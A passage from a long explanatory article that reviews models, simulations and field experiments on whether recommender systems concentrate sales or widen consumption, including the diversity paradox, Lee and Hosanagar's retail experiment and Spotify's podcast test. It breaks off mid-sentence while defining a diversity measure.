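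The average Gini coefficient falls only at extreme values of *p* and *r*. With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, a product that 1 percent of buyers would choose ends up with 90 percent of sales about 42 percent of the time, and the average Gini falls from 0.49 to 0.46. Fleder and Hosanagar attribute most such cases to the assumption that the two products start with equal sales, which is implausible when almost everyone prefers one of them.

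The model leaves out most of what could make recommendations widen consumption. Its buyers already know both products, so recommendations can't provide the benefit Anderson expected, which was telling people about products they didn't know. The buyers all have the same tastes, so the system has nothing to personalise, and they accept a poor recommendation as readily as a good one. The model shows that a loop can enlarge a product's lead and let luck decide which product wins, but not that this happens in a shop with thousands of products.

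### The diversity paradox

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated a market with 50 consumers and 50 products, each at a point on a map of tastes. Consumers knew most of the products near the centre and a few close to themselves, and they preferred products near their own position. A recommendation made a consumer permanently aware of a product and briefly made it more attractive. The first system recommended the most popular product among similar customers. The second divided each product's popularity among those customers by its total sales, to reduce the advantage of bestsellers.

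| | No recommendations | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Under the second system, each person bought a wider range of products while sales as a whole became more concentrated. Later researchers call this combination the diversity paradox, and it also appeared in the earlier example with four users. In 16 percent of the 1,000 runs, however, the second system made sales more even.

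Most of the concentration arose because recommendations made products more attractive. When recommendations only informed consumers, the first system raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4 percent, and the second lowered it by the same amount. If consumers had already seen a list of the top five bestsellers, the Gini coefficient started at 0.85, and both systems lowered it. The second system's effect also reversed when consumers had a strong taste for variety, because they passed over the popular suggestions and accepted the less popular ones.

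### A market run eight times

The loop also depends on people responding to popularity, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started at zero.

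Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A song's share of downloads was also less predictable, differing more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in that group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. These results resemble those of the two-urn model when preferences are mild and recommendations are strong.

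The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants who saw the counts also saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Both inequality and unpredictability increased. The second version is closer to a recommender system, but people may have chosen the top songs because others liked them or because they came first.

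*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the experimenters inverted the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking as a whole did not. False popularity counts can therefore start a loop between recommendations and consumption.

Both experiments showed everyone in a world the same counts, without a recommender system or any personalisation, so the results apply most directly to charts and bestseller lists. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it, and thought the short list of songs had weakened the effect. A personalised system could also weaken it by showing different people different songs.

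### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Recent simulations add personalisation and start from real records. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. They trained each algorithm on the first months of data, then simulated 24 monthly rounds. Each simulated day, every user made as many choices as they had in reality, but the simulation determined what they chose. After each month, the algorithm retrained on the choices it had helped produce.

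The main setting was the adoption rate, the probability that a choice comes from the recommendations instead of the user's own preferences. It plays the same role as *r* in the two-urn model. The researchers tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with eight algorithms and ran each combination five times. Six algorithms were forms of collaborative filtering, from the item-based method to neural networks, and two were hybrids that also used features of the users and items. When simulated users followed the system, they picked from a list of 20 items and were more likely to pick those with higher scores.

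| As adoption rises from 0 to 1 | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Gini (all users' consumption together) | Generally rises, from 0.71 to 0.95 in the worst case | Changes little, usually highest at middle rates |
| Individual Gini (how unevenly one person consumes) | Changes little, with a clear fall for some algorithms | Falls sharply for all eight |
| Overlap between users' items | More than doubles for three algorithms | Rises by 15% at most |

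The Amazon results fit the diversity paradox, at least for the algorithms that made individual consumption more even. On Last.fm the paradox is much weaker. The most popular artists gained plays but almost no new listeners, so the extra plays came from people who already listened to them. The item-based method even brought new listeners to niche artists.

SpectralCF, an algorithm that looks for broad patterns in the network linking users to items, produced the worst case. In the test before the simulation began, its recommendations covered only 1.7 percent of the Amazon items, or about 25 of 1,448. The other two algorithms with steep increases in concentration, BPR and DCN-V2, covered 7.5 and 4.1 percent. The remaining five covered between 39 and 71 percent. If everyone follows a system that recommends 25 items, consumption has to become concentrated, whether or not the system retrains. Narrow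 recommendations at the outset therefore explain much of the rise to 0.95, and it is unclear how much the loop added.

The Amazon "items" also appear to be product categories. The paper's examples are "coffee" and "electrical outlet", and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes its Amazon data as purchases across 1,561 categories. Under SpectralCF, coffee purchases rose 36 percent when the adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, while electrical outlet purchases fell 86 percent, though a real customer with a broken outlet would still replace it. The result also cannot show whether people bought a famous brand of coffee or an obscure one, which is what matters for the long tail.

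That earlier version, which used seven methods and a larger group of customers, is another reason not to treat the worst case as typical. The most accurate method, a neural network called NeuMF, left the collective Gini at full adoption close to its level without recommendations and reduced the overlap between users by a third. LightGCN, which passes information along the links between users and items, more than doubled the overlap and recommended only the 20 most popular items. Individual diversity rose mainly among medium and heavy buyers and changed little among the lightest tenth.

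### Does individual diversity erode over time?

In the 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion. At the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly. But when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed users month by month, the individual Gini rose steadily under every algorithm. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

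The rise occurred at every adoption rate, including zero. According to the 2025 version, users at zero adoption follow the choice rule alone, without any influence from the recommender. Individual diversity therefore fell even when nobody received a recommendation. The paths were similar at all adoption rates, although those with higher adoption mostly started from a lower Gini. Since the decline was much the same without recommendations, they cannot be its main cause.

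The likelier cause is the rule for choices that users make on their own. It gives each user a set of candidates, of which 40 percent are the month's most popular items, 40 percent are the items the user has consumed most, and 20 percent are random items new to the user. The simulation then picks one, with a probability that depends on the item's popularity, a bonus for rare items and some random noise. Leaving aside the bonus and the noise, an item with *s* past purchases gets a weight proportional to

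(1 + *s*)^(*G*/*τ*)

where *G* is the user's own Gini coefficient and *τ* reflects how much the user explores. With *G* = 0.5 and *τ* = 1, an item with 1,000 purchases gets 9.5 times the weight of an item with 10. If the user's consumption becomes more uneven and *G* rises to 0.7, the ratio rises to about 24. The rule thus contains a loop of its own. Popular items and old favourites attract more choices, the user's consumption becomes more uneven, and the pull of popularity gets stronger.

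The measure adds to the problem because the individual Gini covers only items the person has already consumed, so it can rise while they explore. Suppose someone has played two artists once each, which gives a Gini of 0. They then play one of them eight more times and try three new artists once each. They have now played five artists instead of two, but their Gini has risen to 0.49. A growing history with a few favourites will often look like declining diversity on this measure.

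Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence about recommendations, because the only thing that varies is how often simulated users follow them. On Amazon, most of the algorithms concentrated purchases more than the choice rule did on its own. The size of the difference still depends on that rule, because it produces the 0.71 at zero adoption but doesn't affect the 0.95 at full adoption, when nobody uses it. If simulated users cared less about popularity, the 0.71 would probably be lower and the increase larger.

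### One exponent, opposite results

An older simulation isolates the part of an algorithm that can decide the outcome. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, started from film ratings by about 1,000 users each of MovieLens and Netflix. In every round, each user dropped their oldest film and took a new one, which kept the total amount of consumption fixed. The system used item-based collaborative filtering and scored the similarity of two films as

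number of shared users ÷ (users of the first film × users of the second)^*θ*

The exponent *θ* covers all three ways of ranking books in the gardening example. At 0 the system counts shared buyers, at 0.5 it uses cosine similarity, and at 1 it ranks items as the comparison with chance does. When users always followed the recommendations, the simulation settled at these Gini coefficients:

| | Original data | *θ* = 0 | *θ* = 1 |
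|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Netflix | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The same loop therefore produced either a few giant hits or a fairly even market, depending on *θ*. Concentration stayed much the same until *θ* reached about 0.6 and then fell quickly, so cosine similarity gave nearly the same result as counting shared buyers.

Consumption could be even more concentrated with recommendations than if people chose films in proportion to their popularity. People choosing that way could pick any film, whereas the system showed each user only 20. If those lists overlap, most choices go to a few films.

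The even outcome at *θ* = 1 also required plenty of data. When the researchers removed many of the original ratings, the same setting produced high concentration. A film with only a few users could lose all of them, and collaborative filtering could then never recommend it again. For the same reason, after switching *θ* from 1 to 0 had concentrated an even market, switching it back restored only part of the evenness. Real catalogues have far less data per item than these two samples, so they are probably closer to the case with fewer ratings.

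### When must a winner emerge?

Simulations show what happens at the settings someone tried. Mathematical models can sometimes establish what must happen across a whole range of settings. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, modelled users who choose among competing channels. The probability that a user engages with a channel in the next round is

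*α* × (engagement among the people who influence the user) + *β* × (the channel's share of all engagement) + *γ* × (the channel's quality)

where the three weights add up to 1. If quality has no weight, the other two do, and every user can influence every other directly or through intermediaries, then one channel eventually takes all the engagement and keeps it. If every channel has some quality and quality counts, no monopoly is permanent. But when quality counts for little, one channel can dominate for a long time before another replaces it.

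This differs from the two-urn model, where a lead can become permanent even though many buyers keep preferring the other product. The two-urn recommender counts every sale since the beginning, so a product that leads by a thousand sales stays ahead through any ordinary run of bad luck. In the model by Ravazzi and colleagues, popularity depends only on the latest round, so a run of luck can always displace the leader. Hits should therefore change more often on a platform that trains on recent behaviour, though the top item's share won't necessarily be smaller.

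Users can also leave. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) modelled a service with two groups of users, who like different kinds of items. The service guesses each visitor's group from their features. People who get suitable recommendations visit more often, and people who don't visit less, which also leaves the service with less data about their group. The authors proved that the two groups cannot both drift away. If the groups' features overlap, however, group B begins to drift away once group A's share of users exceeds

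*s** = *a*_B‖*μ*_B‖² ÷ (*a*_A⟨*μ*_A, *μ*_B⟩ + *a*_B‖*μ*_B‖²)

Here *a* is how often each group visits, and *μ* is the average of its users' features. The term ⟨*μ*_A, *μ*_B⟩ measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction, adjusted for the variation among users. The more closely they align, the lower the threshold, because a system tuned to one group then misjudges more of the other. If the averages point in opposite directions, the system can distinguish the groups, and both stay.

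Group B can lose out even when it is as large as group A. In the paper's standard example the threshold was 0.35, so group B left when group A made up half of users, and both groups stayed when group A made up a quarter. The threshold also moves as visiting habits change. In one run with equal groups, it began at 0.53 and both groups were visiting more often. It then fell to 0.49 and group B started to leave, although a service that checked only the early trend would have expected to keep both groups.

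Shashidhar and colleagues compared the model with about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, versus about a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This fits the model, but the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as age or how many services they use. The model describes users and doesn't directly predict the market shares of items. Still, if niche listeners leave, consumption on the service will become more concentrated even if nobody's taste changes.

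Creators can leave for the same reason. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with two groups of 100 users, who prefer a mainstream creator, and a group of 10, who prefer a niche one. If the system shows everyone their favourite, the niche creator receives 10 of 210 recommendations, or about 5 percent. The example assumes that creators tend to quit when their share is below 10 percent, so the niche creator is likely to leave. If that happens, the value of the small group's best remaining option falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The catalogue can therefore shrink even when every user is recommended their favourite. The two-urn model and the simulations above keep their products fixed, so they leave out this route to concentration.

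### What simulations can show about real platforms

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) likens many simulations of recommender systems to laboratory experiments. Its main example is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods, which looks nothing like a real city but shows that one simple preference among residents is enough to produce segregation. Similarly, the two-urn model shows that favouring whichever item is ahead is enough to turn a lucky item into a hit. The model does not show that this happens on Amazon or Spotify, or that it outweighs other causes.

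The results can also depend on details that look minor. A 2018 simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt found that recommender systems make similar users behave more alike than they would under an ideal system that knows everyone's true preferences. The simulation paired similar users according to the algorithm's current estimate of their tastes. When Winecoff and colleagues tried to reproduce it, they at first paired users by their true tastes, a difference of one line of code among hundreds. Both definitions of similarity are reasonable, but the second reversed the result for matrix factorisation and content-based recommendation, which made users less alike than the ideal system did.

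Disagreements between simulations are therefore hard to interpret. Winecoff and colleagues discuss four studies of whether recommendations narrow people's tastes. Two attributed narrowing to the algorithms and two to users' own behaviour. The studies differed in how users chose, how the systems worked and what counted as narrowing. One measured how similar a person's successive choices were, and another measured how much different people's choices overlapped. Recommendations can make a person's successive choices less similar while increasing the overlap between people, which is the diversity paradox again.

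A simulation is most convincing when its result holds under different assumptions and can be compared with a run without recommendations. The Amazon simulation included such a run, and its collective results hold for most of the algorithms, but they depend on a single rule for how people choose. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this rule ignores prices, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty. The most important number in the two-urn model is how often customers buy something because a system recommended it, and no simulation can measure that. To measure it, a shop has to show recommendations to some customers and withhold them from others, as a later field experiment in retail did.

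## What happened to sales when shops added recommendations?

In August 2013, one of the five largest retailers in North America ran such an experiment on its Canadian website. For two weeks, a random selection of visitors saw recommendations and the rest saw none. Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed the results for 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* Hosanagar had co-written the two-urn model, so the experiment also tested whether the concentration he had predicted would appear in a real shop.

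### Sales became more concentrated

On each product page, one group saw a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", and a second group saw a panel listing what buyers of the item had also purchased. Both panels used item-based collaborative filtering and usually showed six products. The software started from the product on the page and adjusted the list to the visitor's history, if there was any.

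| | No recommendations | View-based panel | Purchase-based panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 876,301 | 124,770 | 137,167 |
| Buyers | 12,851 | 1,904 | 2,019 |
| Items bought | 31,409 | 4,687 | 5,170 |
| Items bought per 100 visitors | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Visitors who saw either panel bought about 5 percent more items on average, and their purchases were less evenly spread across the retailer's subcategories, which are types of product such as speakers or desktop computers. Lee and Hosanagar measured this with the Gini coefficient, which was higher with both panels. To check whether chance could explain the difference, they shuffled visitors between the groups at random 1,000 times and recalculated it each time. The shuffled groups almost never differed as much as the real ones.

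The purchase-based panel had the larger effect overall. It raised the Gini coefficient from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pet products and from 0.71 to 0.81 in toys, but left it at 0.74 in clothing. The coefficient rose by a statistically significant amount in 7 of the retailer's 16 departments with the purchase-based panel and in 4 with the view-based panel. Neither panel significantly reduced it in any department. When Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration across individual products instead of subcategories, it rose significantly in all 16 departments with both panels.

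Product-level comparisons can mislead because a smaller group's purchases look more concentrated even if its tastes are the same. The purchase-based group made 5,170 purchases, so at least 77,000 of the 82,290 products had no sales in that group. The control group made six times as many purchases, so it bought a wider range of products. Lee and Hosanagar allowed for this by drawing repeated random samples from the control group, and reached similar conclusions when they gave every group the same number of users.

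Their figures for market share show where the change took place:

| Subcategories, ranked by sales | Share without recommendations | Share with purchase-based panel |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Second to fifth | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Rest of the top quarter | 71.5% | 69.5% |
| Second quarter | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| Bottom half | 3.9% | 3.2% |

The leading subcategory's share more than doubled, which accounts for about three-quarters of the top five's gain. The leading subcategory can differ between the two groups. Among films, for instance, action sold best without recommendations and comedy sold best with the purchase-based panel. These shares are for types of product, not individual products.

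### How people can explore more and still converge

Individual diversity did not clearly fall. On average, people who saw a recommendation panel viewed and bought from a very slightly wider range of subcategories. With the purchase-based panel, individual purchases became significantly more varied in groceries and baby products but less varied in toys.

The experiment was poorly suited to measuring changes in the variety each person bought, because most buyers bought only one item. In automotive products, the average individual Gini coefficient for purchases was 0.9706 in all three groups. That equals 1 − 1/34, the value for someone who buys from only one of 34 subcategories, so apparently nobody bought from more than one. Recommendations could have changed buyers' interests considerably without changing this number.

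Lee and Hosanagar also analyzed co-purchase networks, in which each point is a subcategory, sized by its share of sales. A line joins two subcategories if at least one customer bought from both. The network has many lines when individual customers buy a wide range of things, and a few very large points when the market is concentrated.

With the purchase-based panel, the leading subcategory in the network had links to 61 others after adjustment for group size, compared with 43 in the control group. The top five subcategories averaged 52 links, compared with 36 in the control group.

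Suppose one customer buys a horror film, another a western and a third a musical, and recommendations then persuade each of them to add a comedy. Each customer now buys from two genres instead of one, and the network has gained three lines. But all three lead to comedy, which has gone from no sales to half the market.

Film sales in the experiment followed this pattern, with individual diversity rising and aggregate diversity falling, both significantly. The leading genre's share was 11 percentage points higher with the purchase-based panel than in the control group. But only 993 people in the experiment bought films, and if they divided between the groups as other buyers did, about 120 of them saw the purchase-based panel.

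Several features of the panels could have pushed different people towards the same products. A visitor with no history got the same list as every other new visitor to that page, and about half of all visitors were new. Purchase-based recommendations also tend to show products that go with the one on the page, while view-based ones tend to show alternatives. Batteries go with toys, torches and remote controls, so shoppers who came for different things could all buy batteries.

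People who buy more also have more purchases in common, even if their tastes haven't changed. An earlier study of music buyers, which Hosanagar co-wrote, separated this effect from a change in what people choose. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study found both effects. After listeners began receiving recommendations through an iTunes add-on, they bought more songs, and their mix of songs became more like other people's.

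### Larger sales, smaller shares

Whether a product that loses market share still sells more depends on how much total sales grow. If total sales grow by a fraction *g* and a product's share changes from *s* to *s*′, then

new sales ÷ old sales = (1 + *g*) × *s*′/*s*

When total sales grow by 5 percent, a product sells more only if it keeps at least 95 percent of its old share. For films, the purchase-based panel increased the number of items bought by 35 percent, so a film could lose a quarter of its share and still sell slightly more than before.

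Lee and Hosanagar concluded that niche products gained sales in absolute terms. They ranked the subcategories from least to most popular and kept a running total of purchases per user. The total was higher with either panel than in the control group at every point in the ranking, including the bottom quarter and the bottom half. Popular products gained more, so the less popular ones lost share.

The loss of share is better established than the absolute gain. According to the market shares above, the less popular three-quarters of subcategories had 18.5 percent of sales without recommendations and 16.0 percent with the purchase-based panel. Total purchases rose by about 5 percent, so the 16.0 percent share equals about 16.8 percent of the total without recommendations. These subcategories therefore sold about 9 percent less than they did without recommendations. The running totals suggest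 that their sales rose, and Lee and Hosanagar don't explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the two calculations treat unsold subcategories differently. If the running totals leave them out, the smallest possible entry is one sale among 2,019 buyers in the purchase-based group and one among 12,851 in the control group. That is about six times as many sales per buyer in the smaller group, so its lowest-ranked subcategories would appear to sell better even if recommendations had no effect. Because each group is ranked by its own sales, the rankings also can't be used to compare a particular niche product's sales between groups. An absolute gain remains plausible for films, where total sales grew so much, but is doubtful for the shop as a whole.

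Which of the two results matters more depends on the producer. Lee and Hosanagar point out that higher sales can lower the cost of each unit or pay for better equipment, while a smaller market share can mean that fewer customers think of the product. They advise makers of niche products not to rely on recommendations alone. A publisher could, for example, discount an obscure book for readers of a popular one on the same subject, so that the two books start appearing together in purchase records.

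### Two weeks and two algorithms

The experiment measured only the immediate effect of showing recommendations, because the groups that saw them were too small to drive the feedback loop. The software retrained every three days on data from the whole site, but the group shown purchase-based recommendations made only 12.5 percent of all purchases, so about seven-eighths of new sales data came from people who had never seen those recommendations. If the retailer had shown recommendations to everyone for years, the loop could have made sales even more concentrated, as it usually does in the two-urn model.

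The two-week limit also excludes purchases people made later, after thinking about a product a panel had shown them. Lee and Hosanagar saw no reason why these purchases would favour popular or niche products.

Both algorithms were typical of their time. The company that ran the test told the researchers that only two of its several hundred clients with recommender systems used content-based recommendation. The results probably applied to many shops in 2013, but they are weaker evidence about the neural networks that many shops use now.

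The researchers also had no record of which products the panels displayed, so they couldn't tell whether the panels mostly listed popular products or whether customers picked the popular ones from a more varied list. For the same reason, they couldn't explain why the purchase-based panel had the larger effect. Its suggestions may have been better, or shoppers may have found "also purchased" more persuasive than "also viewed".

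Sales may become more concentrated even without collaborative filtering. Another paper by Lee and Hosanagar, on film sales at a large North American retailer, also studied a panel that listed the items a customer had recently viewed. Pappalardo and colleagues report that this panel also reduced aggregate diversity. The panel showed customers only items they had already seen, so reminders alone may lead to more purchases of popular products than of obscure ones.

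### Experiments with different results

A longer experiment ran for 120 days in 2014 at an online fashion retailer in South Korea (Lee, Gopal and Park, 2020, *Different but Equal?*). About half of the customers saw a panel of recommendations from item-based collaborative filtering, and the rest saw no panel. Among the 77,305 people who bought something, recommendations raised spending by 4.6 percent but had no direct effect on sales diversity.

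The feedback loop had a better chance to operate in this test, which lasted longer and showed recommendations to half of the customers. If the system retrained on recent sales, as such systems usually do, the result is some evidence that the loop was weak in this shop. But most customers may have ignored the panel, which would make a small change in the distribution of sales hard to detect. People who made at least one purchase on a mobile device spent about a fifth more when they had recommendations, while the three-quarters who bought only on computers spent no more than before.

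The same researchers later ran a three-day test in which the control group saw popular products instead of an empty space. Customers viewed and bought more of the recommended products, and the products they viewed became more varied. Sales diversity again did not change significantly, according to Pappalardo and colleagues.

Viewing and buying also diverged in a laboratory experiment by Yi and colleagues, which the same survey describes. Participants who saw recommendations looked at a wider range of products than those who didn't, but they bought fewer products and concentrated their purchases on the most popular ones. The effect was stronger for goods that buyers can judge from a description, such as computers, than for music.

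Molaie and Lee (2022), in *Economic corollaries of personalized recommendations*, compared two newer methods in a randomised field experiment. Neural collaborative filtering uses a neural network to learn from people's histories, while deep content filtering uses one to learn from the features of items. They concluded that a recommender system can make overall sales more or less diverse, depending on its design.

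Each customer's purchases became less varied in their experiment, whereas those of film buyers in Canada became more varied. Total sales can still become more evenly spread across products when each customer buys a narrower range, as long as different customers buy different products.

### A music shop with five kinds of customer

The clearest result in favour of the long tail comes from an artificial shop. Matt, Hess and Weiß (2013), in *The Differences Between Recommender Technologies in Their Impact on Sales Diversity*, built a website with 277 music tracks and asked 507 people to choose five each. Every tenth participant would receive their chosen tracks for free, so people had a reason to pick music they wanted. The researchers first had everyone rate 12 other tracks, then randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the shop.

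One version had no recommendations. The others each suggested five tracks, which the website described as personal recommendations whatever their source. The collaborative filter found the most similar person among 32 earlier participants and suggested that person's five choices. The content-based system used software that compared the sound of the tracks. Of the other two versions, one suggested the five bestsellers among the earlier participants and the other suggested five random tracks.

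| | None | Collaborative | Content-based | Bestsellers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tracks recommended | – | 90 | 39 | 5 | 229 |
| Share of recommendations bought | – | 12.8% | 10.0% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Gini coefficient of purchases | 0.646 | 0.619 | 0.616 | 0.645 | 0.612 |
| Purchases outside the top 5% of tracks | 71.2% | 74.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 73.3% |

Collaborative filtering made purchases slightly more even, the opposite of what Matt and colleagues had predicted. Their system differed from a shop's in ways that probably explain this. It never retrained, so it had no feedback loop. It also based its recommendations on the choices of one similar person, whereas the Canadian retailer's software combined the records of many. One person's choices often include something unusual, but a ranking based on many people's choices tends to put the same favourites at the top.

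Random suggestions evened out purchases about as much as either algorithm did, so matching music to taste may have contributed little to this effect. People in the four groups with recommendations typically played 31 or 32 tracks, compared with 27 in the group without recommendations. Hearing a few extra tracks may have been enough to spread their choices.

With the bestseller list, the top 5 percent of tracks increased their share of purchases from 28.8 to 32.2 percent. The overall Gini coefficient barely changed because sales among the moderately popular and less popular tracks became more even at the same time, which offset the increase at the top.

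All of these differences could be partly due to chance. Each group had only about 100 people, who together made about 500 purchases. The researchers resampled each group's purchases 1,000 times, then ran a statistical test that treated the resamples as separate observations. This makes small differences look more certain than they are, because taking more resamples adds no new data.

In *A factual and perceptional framework for assessing diversity effects of online recommender systems* (2019), Matt, Hess and Weiss reported a follow-up with a representative sample of consumers. Of the methods they tested, only collaborative filtering could increase sales diversity. This supports the surprising earlier result for collaborative filtering, but not the earlier gains from content-based and random recommendations. Some effects depended on how much the shop knew about its customers' preferences.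 Participants' impressions of how varied the recommendations were did not always match the effect on sales.

An artificial shop with 277 tracks is a poor guide to one with 82,290 products, where customers can't sample a tenth of the catalogue in ten minutes. The Canadian experiment is therefore better evidence about large shops. But the results from Korea show that recommendations don't always concentrate sales, even in large shops.

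"No recommendations" can also mean different things in different shops, because customers who see no recommendations still find products through search boxes, menus and advertisements. In *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, Wan, Kumar and Li (2023) say recommendations might help by showing products that offer more value, making the website easier to navigate, or giving people more product information. If recommendations mainly save people from using the menus, their effect on sales concentration depends on which products the menus put first.

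### The observational case for a longer tail

Several studies of sales records, without a control group, have linked recommendations to a longer tail. In the best known, Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan (2012) followed more than 250,000 books on Amazon for 28 days in 2007. They used the links between books that customers had bought together to estimate how much recommendations influenced demand. Where that influence was stronger, demand and revenue were spread more evenly across books.

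However, the links are themselves based on sales. Suppose cookbook buyers have varied tastes and thriller buyers mostly want the same few titles. Cookbook sales will be spread more evenly across titles, and links between cookbooks will lead to a wider range of titles. Researchers would then find that widely spread links go with widely spread sales, even if no customer ever clicked on a link. To rule this out, they would need to hide the links from some customers, as the Canadian retailer did with its panels.

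Two smaller studies of online bookselling have the same problem. Pappalardo and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues, using Amazon data, found recommendations more effective for less popular books than for popular ones. Pathak and colleagues studied Amazon and Barnes & Noble and found that books sold better when more books, and more popular ones, linked to them. They suggested that this might lengthen the tail. But a book that becomes popular for other reasons will also gain links, so its higher sales may cause the links as well as result from them.

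Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011) compared sales from the website and the printed catalogue of a women's clothing company over four weeks in 2006. Both offered the same 734 products, yet sales were more evenly spread across products on the website. The larger selection usually available online therefore can't explain the difference.

This result is often cited as evidence that recommendations lengthen the tail, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the website's other tools, such as search. Lee and Hosanagar also point out that the company did not use collaborative filtering. The study is good evidence that shopping online can spread demand, but it does not directly test collaborative filtering, the method that concentrated sales in Canada.

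Search and recommendations may work in opposite directions. Hinz, Eckert and Skiera (2011) examined 843,922 purchases by 143,939 customers of a video-on-demand service over 111 weeks. According to Lee, Gopal and Park's summary, recommendations moved demand from niche titles towards blockbusters, and search functions did the reverse. The study had no randomised control group, so it can't establish that recommendations and search caused these shifts. If the pattern is real, a website can sell more obscure items than a printed catalogue even while its recommendations favour hits.

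## Does personalisation spread consumption more than popularity lists do?

Most shops and streaming services that dropped personalised recommendations would show a chart, a bestseller list or an editor's selection instead. Personalised recommendations may spread consumption more than those alternatives do, even if they concentrate sales compared with showing nothing, as Lee and Hosanagar found at a Canadian retailer.

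### Why the baseline can reverse the result

Suppose four users would choose items A, B, C and D, one each, without recommendations. A popularity list leads all four to A and B, while personalised lists lead some of them to add a popular item to their own choice.

| | No recommendations | Popularity list | Personalised lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | A | A, B | A, B |
| Second user | B | A, B | A, B |
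| Third user | C | A, B | A, C |
| Fourth user | D | A, B | D |
| Different items per user | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Gini coefficient over the four items | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The variety of individuals' consumption and the concentration of the market are both highest with the popularity list, lower with the personalised lists, and lowest with no recommendations.

If every user sees the same ten items, those ten take all the slots, so personalised lists of the same length can only match that concentration of exposure or reduce it. Tucker and Zhang, in *Long Tail or Steep Tail?*, point out that the internet makes it easier to find out what is popular as well as what is obscure, which could produce a "steep tail" as customers flock to the hits.

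Personalised lists can show a wider range of items than a bestseller list and still concentrate sales more, because people may act on personalised recommendations more often. Suppose ten hits receive 20 percent of the purchases people make on their own, all the purchases from a bestseller list and 40 percent of the purchases from personalised lists. If 5 percent of purchases come from recommendations, the hits get 24 percent of sales with the bestseller list and 21 percent with personalised lists. But if customers make 30 percent of their purchases from personalised lists, the hits' share rises to 26 percent. Only an experiment can show whether the wider range or the more frequent use has the larger effect.

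### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses such an experiment, which Spotify ran for two weeks from 18 April 2019. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. All saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For about half, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

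So the control group saw many charts, one for each demographic group. A single worldwide chart would probably have concentrated listening more and made personalisation look better. Spotify did not update either kind of list during the test, so the experiment excluded the feedback loop.

| | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who streamed a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36% |
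| Streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +29% |
| Variety of categories per listener (entropy) | 0.620 | 0.549 | −12% |
| Difference between listeners (intragroup diversity) | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6% |
| Gini coefficient, 1,000 most-streamed podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7% |

All of the growth in streaming came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

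Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity with Shannon entropy. If *s* is the share of a person's streams that belongs to a category, the entropy is

−Σ *s* ln *s*, added up over Spotify's 13 podcast categories.

Entropy is 0 for someone who listens to a single category and 0.69 for someone who divides their listening equally between two. Average entropy among listeners was 11.5 percent lower with personalised recommendations. Because personalisation also changed who became a listener, the researchers separately estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found a reduction of 11.3 percent. Across all users, counting those who streamed nothing as zero, average entropy rose by 21 percent.

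The reduction among listeners is hard to interpret because a podcast can have several category tags, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among them. A person who plays one show with four tags scores 1.39, while a person who plays two different true-crime shows scores 0 if each has only that tag. Listeners in both groups averaged only about one and a half streams, so the tags on a single show could determine a person's score. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the reduction came from people choosing shows with fewer tags.

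Their main aggregate measure, intragroup diversity, also needs care. It compares each listener's mix of categories, Γ*ⱼ*, with the average mix, Γ̄:

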